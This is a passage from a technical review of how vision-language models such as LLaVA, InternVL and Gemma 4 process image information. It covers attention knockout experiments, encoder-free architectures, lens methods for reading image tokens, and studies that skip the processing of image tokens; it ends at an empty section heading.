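LLaVA's vocabulary has 32,000 items. If "ear" ranks first for an ear patch, the score is 1. If it ranks tenth, the score is $1 - \log 10 / \log 32000 = 0.78$, and if it ranks thousandth, 0.33. Most parts cover several patches, and each part gets the score of its best patch, which raises the score expected by chance. With random ranks, the average would be about 0.10 for one patch and about 0.35 for the best of 20 independent patches.

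With no attention blocked, LLaVA-1.5 13B's average scores ranged from 0.82 for parts of people to 0.92 for parts of cows. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a rank of about three. The scores had no clear relation to how often the part names occurred in LLaVA's training data, whereas LLaVA-1.5's frequent failures to produce ImageNet class names were related to how often those names occurred there.

CLIP's own text encoder did far worse at naming the parts, even when Takishita and colleagues focused CLIP's summary of the image on the right region. LLaVA's language model could name them from the same image encoder's vectors, so the vectors contained the information, and CLIP's poor result was probably due to its text encoder.

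### Cutting the ear off from the cat

The weights that a position gives to itself and to others in an attention layer sum to one, and attention knockout sets chosen weights to zero. *What's in the Image?* (2024) defines it as an extra mask, which gives

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M + B\right)$$

Here $QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ contains the raw attention scores, and $M$ is the causal mask that stops each position in a language model from attending to later ones. The knockout mask $B$ is $-\infty$ for every blocked pair of positions and 0 elsewhere. The remaining weights are then rescaled to sum to one, as in the implementation that *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes. For example, if an ear patch gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to a second ear patch and 0.6 to the rest of the picture, blocking the rest raises both ear-patch weights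 to 0.5.

In the encoder, Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in both directions between the patches of a part, such as an ear, and all other patches. In the language model, they stopped the part's image tokens from attending to earlier image tokens outside the part. The patches of the part could still attend to one another, and so could the patches outside it.

### Four conditions

The results below are for all the parts together. Takishita and colleagues concentrated on LLaVA-1.5 13B and found similar trends in the smaller models.

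| | Language model's attention intact | Language model's attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder's attention intact** | High scores | Slightly lower, and almost unchanged in BakLLaVA |
| **Encoder's attention blocked** | Large recovery, much closer to the high scores than to the collapse | Collapse, with little recovery in later layers |

Blocking the language model's attention made little difference. For most parts, the scores were already fairly high at the language model's first layer, which suggests that the encoder had already related the ear to the cat. The language model could then get this information from the ear's own image tokens.

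When only the encoder's attention was blocked, the language model recovered most of the lost performance. Performance collapsed only when attention was blocked in both the encoder and the language model, and even then some parts remained recognisable on their own. Recognition of a person's leg, for example, fell only slightly.

An experimenter who blocked attention in only one network at a time would have underestimated how much each network's attention matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score was 0.90 with nothing blocked, 0.87 with the language model blocked, 0.80 with the encoder blocked and 0.50 with both blocked. Blocking the language model would lower the score by only 0.03 if the encoder were intact, but by 0.30 if the encoder were already blocked. Blocking both would lower it by 0.40, while the two separate losses add up to only 0.13.

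A small loss therefore doesn't prove that the blocked part contributed nothing. The other part may have been doing the same work, or may have been able to take it over. This is the opposite of the earlier invented example, in which a better language model helped only with a good encoder. A Shapley share would hide the difference by averaging the 0.03 and the 0.30.

The language model's recovery shows that it can combine information from different patches, but most of that ability is unnecessary for this task when the encoder works normally.

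The encoder still did some of the visual processing, however. When Takishita and colleagues blocked the ear in the encoder, the patches around it could still attend to one another in all 24 layers. The language model therefore received a poorly encoded ear next to a well-encoded face and body, and could work out the ear from its surroundings. It did so even though each image token could attend only to earlier ones, and the tokens run from top to bottom, so an ear near the top of a cat comes before most of the cat.

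The score measures how highly the correct part name ranks, but not whether the names of other parts rank just as highly. If the surroundings indicate a cat, the language model might rank "ear", "paw" and "tail" all highly without recovering which part a patch shows. In a separate test, Takishita and colleagues labelled each patch with its top-ranked name. The labels' average overlap with the true outlines was 14.8 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 13B, compared with 22.3 per cent for CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects. LLaVA-1.5 can thus tell parts from one another to some extent, but the researchers did not block attention in this test.

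### Blocking fewer encoder layers

Takishita and colleagues also blocked attention in only the last 6, 12 or 18 of the encoder's 24 layers. With the last six blocked, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored almost the same as with nothing blocked, so its language model could fully replace what those layers contribute to recognising parts. BakLLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 7B scored considerably lower with those layers blocked than with nothing blocked. Their language models are smaller, though BakLLaVA's also comes from a different family.

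The scores fell further when Takishita and colleagues blocked 12 and then 18 layers. Blocking all 24 made almost no further difference. They conclude that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the language model cannot recover.

Their results don't quite support this. If blocking 18 layers is as bad as blocking 24, leaving attention intact in the first six layers barely helped. The unrecoverable loss appeared when they blocked layers 7 to 18, so the middle layers seem to matter most. The early layers may still be essential, because the middle layers build on their output, but testing that would require blocking only the first six.

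Blocking more of the encoder also delayed recognition. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the score normally rises sharply about 20 per cent of the way through the language model and again at about 40 per cent. As Takishita and colleagues blocked more encoder layers, both rises moved to later layers. They think the language model has to rebuild the missing context before it can identify the part. This is some of the best evidence that the language model was doing extra work, because a loss of information alone would lower the scores but not necessarily delay the rises.

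### Why the losses may be exaggerated

Knockout gives a network inputs unlike any in its training, so a drop in performance may partly reflect disruption. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) measured this problem in a task that requires comparing two images. Blocking selected attention from the second image to the first lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, but it also pushed the size of the model's internal vectors outside the normal range in 53 per cent of the test items. In a subset of 500 items, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points on those whose vectors stayed within the range. Such disruption can't explain every loss, because InternVL3.5-8B lost 24.2 points even though its vectors left the range in only 1.9 per cent of items.

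A gentler method keeps the total attention on the first image the same but spreads it evenly or shuffles it among the image's tokens. Takishita and colleagues removed that attention entirely, which may have disrupted the model in other ways, so the collapse they found with both networks blocked may overstate how much recognition depends on context. Such disruption is a less likely explanation for the recovery with only the encoder blocked, because it should have made the recovery smaller.

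The results also all come from one dataset of large, clearly visible people and animals, and from older models with the same CLIP encoder. The experiments measured whether a part's name could be read from its image tokens, but a caption could omit the ear even when the model had identified it. The knockout didn't block attention from a caption's words to the image tokens, so it doesn't show how much that attention matters when a model writes a caption.

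### Training without a pretrained encoder

A language model might take over more of the visual processing if it learned to do so from the start. It must learn this in models without a pretrained encoder, and such models can write good captions.

*Mono-InternVL* (2024) describes a model without a pretrained image encoder. It has 1.8 billion active parameters, some of which only process images. After 0.9 billion training examples, it had CIDEr scores of 87.3 on COCO, 72.7 on Flickr30k and 54.1 on NoCaps without being tuned on those benchmarks. The COCO score was 13.8 points higher than that of MM1, which has a pretrained encoder, according to *Mono-InternVL-1.5* (2025). After 1.1 billion examples, now including COCO images, the Flickr30k score rose to only 77.3, but the NoCaps score more than doubled to 116.5. The difference between these gains is probably due largely to the style of the captions.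 Mono-InternVL-1.5 reached 76.7 on Flickr30k with about 0.5 billion image-text pairs.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tuna-2*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models on question answering. Both started from the language model Qwen2.5, but Tuna-R has a SigLIP 2 encoder and Tuna-2 has none.

| Benchmark | Tuna-2 (no encoder) | Tuna-R (SigLIP 2) |
|---|---|---|
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 65.0 | 63.5 |
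| MMVP (basic visual details) | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| CountBench (counting) | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| OCRBench (text reading) | 79.7 | 78.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 50.7 | 51.1 |

Tuna-R learned faster at first, but Tuna-2 overtook it. That took 300,000 training steps on 550 million image-text pairs, using 64 multi-processor machines, followed by fine-tuning. Seventy per cent of the pairs were used for generating images from text, which may have helped Tuna-2 learn about pixels in a way that predicting captions alone would not.

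Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained 11 sizes of language model with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. They measured the loss on text that accompanied images. At the largest budget they fitted, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss, but they were catching up. The fitted curves have the form

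$$\mathcal{L}(C) = E + K C^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$ is training computation, $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and a larger $\gamma$ means faster improvement. Extrapolating the curves, Chen and colleagues predict that the two kinds of model will be equal at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, far less than recent flagship models use. They expect captions to take considerably longer than charts or scientific figures, because describing natural images depends more on visual detail and less on language.

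Comparisons like these usually leave out the computation used to pretrain the encoder. In *PaliGemma* (2024), for example, the encoder had already learned from 40 billion image-text pairs, while a version of the model without an encoder saw at most 1 billion. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, 2026) therefore trained every part from scratch and counted all the computation. They also tried adding 0.4 billion parameters to different parts of a model whose language model had 1.7 billion. The last column gives the average score on 16 question-answering benchmarks.

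| Extra parameters | Tokens that use them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.0 |
| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | Image | 44.4 |
| Wider or deeper language model | All | 38.6 to 38.8 |
| First eight layers of the language model | Image | 45.0 |
| First eight layers of the language model | All | 40.1 to 42.3 |
| Last eight layers of the language model | Image | 35.1 |

Giving the image tokens their own parameters early on helped with images, and it made little difference whether those parameters were in a separate encoder or inside the language model. Making the language model larger did not help by itself. Across five sizes of language model, versions with neither an encoder nor vision-only parameters needed about three times as much computation to match those with an encoder in both question answering and caption loss.

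Pretraining the encoder gave no advantage over training it from scratch with the language model. Longer contrastive pretraining raised an encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4 to 84.4 per cent, but did not raise the question-answering average. Ge and colleagues had found no benefit from a randomly initialised encoder, but they trained it on only 8 billion tokens, whereas Brown and colleagues' smallest budget was equivalent to 56 billion. Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images that they used later, so pretraining on additional images might still help.

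Their larger compute budgets exceeded the point at which Chen and colleagues predict equal performance, yet the models without an encoder still performed worse. The two studies differ in their models, data and way of counting computation, so this result doesn't refute the prediction, but it does make it less certain, particularly for captions. Tuna-2's advantage is also hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' results. When Brown and colleagues started from a pretrained language model, as Liu and colleagues did, the version without an encoder fell further behind. Tuna-2's larger model and its training on image generation may explain the difference.

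Developers have not settled on one design either. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), only the family's 12-billion-parameter model lacks a vision encoder; the others have encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder, but Brown and colleagues note that a successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one.

Ge and colleagues also applied their patch-shuffling test to released models, using images of documents, where reading depends on how the patches are arranged. Shuffling increased the loss by 0.65 to 0.82 nats for recent models with encoders and by 0.53 to 0.76 nats for models without them, including Gemma 4 12B and Mono-InternVL. For LLaVA-1.5, which has an encoder but processes images at low resolution, the increase was only 0.19 nats.

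### Where the encoder's work goes

When a model has no separate image encoder, researchers can't ask which of two networks its captioning ability comes from. They can still ask which layers turn pixels into usable information, and whether text changes that process.

In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) trained linear probes to identify 31 kinds of object or scene from the average of a model's image tokens. In Gemma 4 12B, accuracy rose from 8.4 per cent at the input to 95.5 per cent at layer 21 of 48. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, accuracy was already 94.2 per cent at the language model's input. Ogata and Nakashima also added noise to Gemma's image tokens, one layer at a time, while asking the model whether the pictured thing was alive. Up to about layer 23, the noise made the answers useless. After that it had almost no effect, so the model had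 already extracted the information it used from those tokens.

Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, place the boundary earlier. They gave Gemma 4 12B photographs with a matching caption, an unrelated caption or none. Up to about layer 12, the image tokens were nearly the same whatever text, if any, came before them. They then processed the text, image and sound in separate runs and combined the runs at a chosen layer. Accuracy on questions that require all three stayed close to the usual 40.4 per cent when they combined the runs by layer 12, and fell to chance when they combined them much later. The early layers therefore work much like a separate encoder, although the architecture doesn't force them to.

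On their own, these layers encoded images less well than a small SigLIP 2 encoder. Gemma's tenth layer averaged 58.4 over ten image classification and clustering tasks, compared with 73.6 for SigLIP 2, and scored 53.7 against 92.9 on pet breeds. However, Harwath and colleagues tested only the first 12 layers, and Ogata and Nakashima's probes did best at layer 21. Between those layers, Gemma seems to continue recognising what is in the image while the text is already influencing its image tokens, so no single boundary would cleanly separate vision from language.

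Knockout can still identify routes that a caption depends on in such models. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports an example from Chameleon-7B, which receives images as discrete codes in the same sequence as text. When the researchers stopped text from attending to one marker token at the end of the image, the model's caption score fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on COCO and from 0.34 to 0.04 on Flickr30k. Its question-answering score on VQAv2 fell less, from 0.51 to 0.25, perhaps because many of the answers can be guessed. The scores fell even though the text could still attend to all the other image tokens.

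## Reading the image tokens as they enter the language model

In a model with a separate encoder, image tokens pass from the encoder to the language model. These tokens may already represent words when they arrive, or the language model may have to translate them first. Researchers have reached both conclusions, partly because they compared the tokens with different kinds of word vector.

### Neurons that turn image content into words

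In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) concluded that the translation from image to language happens inside the language model. They studied one of Merullo and colleagues' models, in which a linear map joins BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to a frozen GPT-J, a language model trained without images.

For 1,000 COCO photographs, they first looked up the five vocabulary items nearest to each image token, then did the same for random vectors. Both sets of words fitted the photographs equally badly, with an average CLIPScore of 19.2, compared with 27.9 for nouns from the human captions. One image token from a photograph of a snowboarder was closest to "heels", "merits" and "flames". The frozen version of ClipCap had produced similar gibberish.

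Schwettmann and colleagues then looked for the place where GPT-J converts these vectors into words. Each layer of GPT-J updates the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ by adding two terms:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The first, $a_i^{\ell}$, comes from attention. The second, $m_i^{\ell}$, comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. GPT-J's feed-forward networks have 16,384 neurons per layer. Each neuron $k$ adds a fixed vector $w_k$, multiplied by the strength $A_{ik}$ with which it activates at that position:

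$$m_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\, w_k$$

Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the neurons that mattered most for a caption by estimating each neuron's effect on the caption's first noun. They multiplied the neuron's value by the gradient of the noun's score with respect to that value. They then applied GPT-J's output step to $w_k$ to find which words the neuron makes more likely. For example, a neuron in layer 14 that activates on horses promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

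About half of the top-ranked neurons promoted mostly recognisable English words. These words fitted the photographs better (CLIPScore 23.4) than words from neurons paired with the wrong photographs (21.7). Most of the neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. GPT-J's weights never changed, so it must have learned from text alone which words these neurons promote.

Switching off the 6,400 top-ranked neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the total, lowered the probability of the caption's first noun by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. In one case, switching off only 50 neurons changed the caption from "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake".

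Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers chose the neurons for their estimated effect on that noun. But the comparison with random neurons and the changes in the captions show that a small part of GPT-J is important for naming what is in the picture. These results do not show that the image tokens lacked meaningful content when they entered the model. That conclusion depends on the nearest-word test, which could also fail to find a match if the tokens resembled words in a form the test did not include.

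### Three lenses

A language model represents the same word by different vectors at different stages. The three main lenses differ in which of these vectors they compare with an image token $h$.

| Lens | Vectors it compares with $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest input embedding | $e_w$, the vector with which word $w$ enters the language model | $\cos(h, e_w)$ |
| Logit lens | $u_w$, the vector that the output step uses to score word $w$ | $u_w \cdot h$ |
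| LatentLens | $r_{s,t}^{\ell}$, the vector for word $t$ of phrase $s$ at layer $\ell$ | $\cos(h, r_{s,t}^{\ell})$ |

Each lens returns the highest-scoring words. Schwettmann and colleagues read the image tokens by finding the nearest input embedding. A word's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so "stories" has the same vector whether it means tales or the floors of a building.

The logit lens, which Takishita and colleagues used to score animal parts, treats an image token as if it were the language model's final output. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the resulting word probabilities as a description of what the patch shows. However, a language model's output step predicts the next word, which may not describe the current position. For example, Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens gave "potato" for an image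 patch containing the written word "couch".

LatentLens is designed to avoid both problems. It runs almost 3 million short descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through the language model and stores up to 20 vectors for each vocabulary item at each of eight layers. Each vector also encodes the preceding words, so the one for "stories" in "building with many stories" represents floors rather than tales. LatentLens then compares an image token with all the stored vectors, including those from other layers, and returns the closest words with the phrases they came from.

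### How many tokens match fitting words

Krojer and colleagues applied the three lenses to 15 models. Nine were their own pairings of three frozen encoders with three frozen language models. The other six were released models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each model and layer, they sampled 100 image patches and gave GPT-5 the lens's top five words for each patch, along with the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 counted a token as interpretable if at least one word was related to the picture.

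Averaged over all models and layers, 68 per cent of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the nearest input embedding and 24 per cent with the logit lens. The two older lenses gave very uneven results. With the nearest input embedding, 34 to 62 per cent of tokens were interpretable in the models built on OLMo-7B, but fewer than 20 per cent in those built on Qwen2-7B. The logit lens worked poorly in early layers and often much better in late ones, where the vectors are closer to the language model's output.

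LatentLens gave high scores from the first layer onwards in the frozen combinations. But in two released models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, an average of between 33 and 35 per cent of tokens were interpretable.

Image tokens also tended to match text from later layers. With OLMo-7B and SigLIP, most of the closest matches for image tokens at the input came from layer 8 of the language model. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, most came from layer 16 at every stage. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". It probably happens because an image token has already taken in content from other patches in the encoder's many layers, so it has more in common with a word that has taken in its context than with one that has just entered the language model.

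This may explain why Schwettmann and colleagues, who compared GPT-J's image tokens only with input embeddings, found nothing readable in them. The linear map is probably not the reason, because the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.2 percentage points when Krojer and colleagues replaced their three-layer connector with a linear one. BEIT's lack of training on text does not obviously explain the result either, because tokens from DINOv2, which also learned from images alone, were as readable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. But Krojer and colleagues did not test BEIT or GPT-J, so the input-embedding explanation remains a guess.

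### How much depends on the judge and the phrases

Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 examples. It agreed with the majority of annotators 84.4 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is about 51 per cent when calculated from these figures. This level of agreement is good enough to support the large difference between LatentLens and the older lenses, but not to treat 68 per cent as a precise measure, especially since the annotators were the researchers.

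The judge's standard was also lenient, since a word counted as a match if it named something visible in the patch, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. About 65 to 75 per cent of the matching words named something visible in the patch. The judge accepted "foreground", "background" and "backdrop" as related ideas, although these words fit many pictures.

In a control experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to make the language model answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The judge still rated about 38 per cent of that model's tokens as interpretable, compared with 72 per cent for the same encoder and language model trained on captions. The matching words were mostly generic ones such as "upper" and "outside". Training on captions makes tokens much more interpretable, but part of the 68 per cent may reflect words that give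 little information about a particular picture.

The choice of stored phrases affects the individual words matched to image tokens more than the overall share of tokens found interpretable. In three frozen combinations, LatentLens found 67 per cent of tokens interpretable with only 1 per cent of the stored vectors and 72 per cent with all of them. But when Krojer and colleagues retrained a connector from a different random start, only half of the top five words stayed the same on average. In another test, they had GPT-4o write new phrases to match 20 image tokens more closely. The best-matching word changed for seven of them, in one case from "beef" to "meats". A lens can only give the closest description in its collection, which may not include the best one.

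The words also give little information about how objects relate to one another. Between 45 and 50 per cent were nouns, although this may partly reflect Visual Genome's emphasis on objects. Matching an image token to "hay", for example, does not show whether the language model still has to infer that two people are sitting *on* the hay.

### Readable tokens and poor captions

In Krojer and colleagues' tests, the models with the most readable tokens did not get the best caption scores, which suggests that readable tokens are not enough for a good caption. The table gives the average score out of 10 for each frozen combination, on detailed captions of 300 images.

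| Frozen language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

Replacing the language model changed the average over the three encoders by at most 0.25 points, far less than the gap between DINOv2 and the other encoders. That gap was similar with each language model, so these results show little evidence that the contributions of the encoder and the language model depend on each other, at least for language models of similar size.

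DINOv2's tokens were just as readable as the others. With LLaMA3-8B, LatentLens found 77 per cent of DINOv2's tokens interpretable and 62 per cent of SigLIP's, yet the captions scored 4.46 with DINOv2 and 6.95 with SigLIP. DINOv2's tokens might match words that are correct but too general, such as "animal" for a horse, which the judge would accept even though a detailed caption would lose points for using them. The language model may also be unable to use the similarity LatentLens detects. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words from LatentLens affect what a model writes.

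In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a model gave a wrong answer, they checked whether its image tokens contained evidence for the right one.

Their method extends the logit lens. If the right answer is "yellow", for example, the method ranks the vocabulary for each image token on the object and calculates the share of competing colours that rank below "yellow". A small classifier combines these scores from all the layers. A similar classifier checks whether the tokens represent the object itself. The image tokens come before the question, so this evidence cannot come from the question's wording.

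The classifiers found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Some of these detections could be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound for the true share $\mu$:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence detected} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{no evidence detected after obscuring the object} \mid \text{error})}$$

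A perfect classifier would never detect evidence that was absent. If this classifier still detects evidence when the object is obscured, it may be relying on other cues, so the lower bound falls accordingly. The lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. These bounds rest on the assumption that obscuring an object is a good substitute for the model never having represented it.

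Like Fu and colleagues' readouts, the classifiers had help the models lacked, in this case the object's location and a list of possible answers. Still, when Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the object, they corrected errors twice as often where the method had found evidence as where it had not. So some of the readable content was usable, even though the models had not used it successfully. The experiment did not include captions, but the same problem could make a caption vague or wrong.

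### Tokens with no image content

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that many image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B are nearly the same for every picture. They took the tokens just after the connector, grouped them by similarity, and divided them into three types, which they call sink, dead and alive.

Sink tokens are related to attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention despite having little content. Because attention weights sum to one, a position with nothing useful to attend to must still assign its attention somewhere. Some of LLaVA's sink tokens have unusually large vectors in CLIP, while others start to attract attention only inside the language model, where they come to resemble the token that marks the beginning of the text. Their vectors hardly differ between pictures. Removing all the sink tokens left the average score on 12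 benchmarks almost unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7. The attention they had received moved to similar tokens in the text.

Dead tokens make up about 30 per cent of the total. They are also nearly the same for every picture, but they receive little attention, and their nearest words are mostly punctuation and fragments. Removing them raised the average score to 53.7, mainly because LLaVA got better at locating objects. Removing the same number of other image tokens at random lowered the average to 50.1.

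In LLaVA-1.5, the remaining 60 per cent or so are alive tokens, which carry the content specific to each picture. Fan and colleagues did not find the same repetitive groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL.

An alive token may not match the name of an object. Fan and colleagues took the image tokens inside the outlined area of each COCO object and looked for the object's label among their nearest input embeddings. Only about 2 per cent matched at the input, and the share rose to about 10 per cent by layer 7 before levelling off. Krojer and colleagues reported far higher figures for LLaVA-1.5, but they compared tokens with words in context and accepted any related word. The lower match rates in Fan and colleagues' stricter test leave more room for the language model to be translating the tokens. The rise over the first seven layers is also what one would expect if some translation happens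 there.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless argue that alive tokens are largely ready for use when they enter the language model. To test how much one token can hold, they made 70 images in which an object or a few characters fitted into a single patch. LLaVA recognised six of the objects and also gave the right colour and number for five of them. It did worse at naming the colour of characters on a different-coloured background, often giving the background colour instead. These results suggest that one token can carry several facts. But the test was small, and LLaVA used its whole language model to answer, so the results don't show that the facts were already in word-like form at the input.

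### Skipping the language model's processing

A more direct test is to stop the language model from processing the image tokens and measure the effect on its output. In LLaVA, the language model normally updates the image tokens in every layer, just as it updates text tokens. *RedundancyLens* (2025) points out that cross-attention models such as Flamingo omit this step, so the text tokens take in content from image tokens that the language model does not update.

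Fan and colleagues made similar changes to LLaVA-1.5-7B. In some versions, they set either $a_i$ or $m_i$ to zero at the image positions in the equation for a layer's update, which removed either attention among the image tokens or their feed-forward processing. In others, the image tokens entered the language model at a later layer. The text could still attend to the image tokens, and the language model processed the text as usual. Fan and colleagues trained each version with its change in place.

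| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention among image tokens | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward processing of image tokens | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Image tokens enter at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
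| Image tokens enter at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

Removing either kind of processing lowered scores on general questions and reading text by at most 1.5 points, and slightly improved the hallucination scores. The clear exception was locating an object from a description, where removing attention among the image tokens lowered the score by 16.8 points. Compared with the table above, Fan and colleagues' detailed results give the two processing rows the other way round. Their discussion matches the table, so the detailed results probably have the labels swapped.

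*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a very similar experiment, with a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained without attention among the image tokens, but concludes instead that this attention is critical. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if the importance of this attention depends on the kind of task. Fan and colleagues' own results show that it can be nearly irrelevant to one group of questions and very important to another.

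None of Fan and colleagues' 12 benchmarks tests captioning. Results on the general questions suggest that naming common objects would suffer little. Descriptions of how things are arranged, such as who is sitting on the hay, might suffer more, given the large loss in locating objects. But the loss may be smaller for captions because they don't require exact coordinates.

Skipping the processing gives stronger evidence than a lens because it tests what the model can do without that processing. However, the model has to be retrained, and the connector and the rest of the language model could adapt during retraining to compensate. The results therefore show that a LLaVA model can learn to do without much of the processing, but an ordinary LLaVA may still rely on it.

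Retraining may also explain why Schwettmann and colleagues got a different result. Their multimodal neurons are in GPT-J's feed-forward networks, and switching some of them off badly damaged captions. Fan and colleagues removed all feed-forward processing of the image tokens in LLaVA, and it lost only 0.9 points on general questions. LLaVA was retrained to work without this processing, whereas GPT-J was not retrained. LLaVA could also still use its feed-forward networks at word positions, after attention had brought the image content there. The tasks, encoders and language models differed as well, so the two results don't contradict each other.

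### Why the tokens change so little

Fan and colleagues and Krojer and colleagues both found that image tokens have much longer vectors than words do. This helps to explain why they change little in the early layers. Suppose a word's vector has length 1, an image token's has length 100, and a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to each. (These lengths are invented.) The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is

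$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.71 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

for the word and the image token respectively. The same update turns the word's vector by 45 degrees and barely moves the image token's.

When Fan and colleagues shrank LLaVA's image token vectors to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them more, but the model's visual understanding got worse. They infer that the connector makes the vectors long so that the image tokens pass through the early layers almost unchanged. This fits with the good results from inserting image tokens at layer 5, and with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens match text from the middle layers.

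How much the image tokens change varies between models. In Krojer and colleagues' frozen combinations, the tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their original vectors through the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model had been trained on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the network. Even a small change can matter if it is in a direction that later layers use.

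### Captions from less processed tokens

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) tested captions directly, using models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families with 3 to 72 billion parameters. While a model was running, they replaced the image tokens at one layer with less processed versions of the same tokens from an earlier layer. They left the text vectors unchanged and let the model continue.

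The new captions had almost the same meaning as the originals, with a similarity close to 1 even when the two layers were far apart. When Ghosh and colleagues instead replaced the text vectors with earlier versions, the captions became less similar as the distance between the layers grew. The models had not been retrained, so adaptation cannot explain why the captions kept nearly the same meaning when the image tokens were changed.

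However, the unchanged text vectors had already passed through the layers before the replacement, where they could have taken in content from normally processed image tokens. The similarity score compares the new caption with the model's original one, so it doesn't measure accuracy, and it could stay high even if a colour or number is wrong. The result is good evidence that later processing of the image tokens adds little to a caption's general meaning, but weaker evidence that it adds little to the details.

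Removing the image tokens did much more damage than replacing them. When Ghosh and colleagues deleted all the image tokens after an early layer, the captions changed sharply. The captions stayed close to the originals only when the tokens were kept until the later layers. Multiple-choice answers were less sensitive, perhaps because the model produces only one token for them, while a caption may need new image content at many points. So the language model doesn't need to change the image tokens much, but it needs continued access to them to write a caption.

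## Tracing image information while the description is written

When the language model predicts a word of a caption, it can attend to the image tokens directly or to earlier text, such as the prompt, whose vectors already contain image information. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel blocked these routes separately to find out which ones a description depends on.

### Blocking the routes

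The researchers mainly studied InternVL2-76B, which joins an image encoder of 6 billion parameters to a language model of about 70 billion. They gave it 80 COCO photographs with the prompt "describe the image", then repeated the experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the sequence they analyzed, the image tokens come first, then the prompt, then the description. A position can attend only to earlier ones, so the vectors for the image and the prompt are complete before the model writes its first word and don't change afterwards.

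Kaduri and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the generated words, the prompt tokens or both from attending to the image tokens. GPT-4 then listed the physical objects in the model's normal description and in the new one, ignoring colours and other attributes, and matched the two lists. Precision $P$ is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the normal one. Recall $R$ is the share of objects in the normal description that survive in the new one. The score combines them:

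$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, InternVL2 normally mentioned seven objects when describing a black cat in a bathroom sink. When the generated words could not attend to the image tokens, it mentioned only the cat and the sink. Precision was 1 and recall 2/7, so the score was 0.44.

People who checked 316 listed objects agreed with GPT-4 in 95.7 per cent of cases. But the score measures agreement with the model's normal description, which may be wrong. An object that is in the photograph counts as an error if the normal description left it out.

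### What the prompt tokens contain

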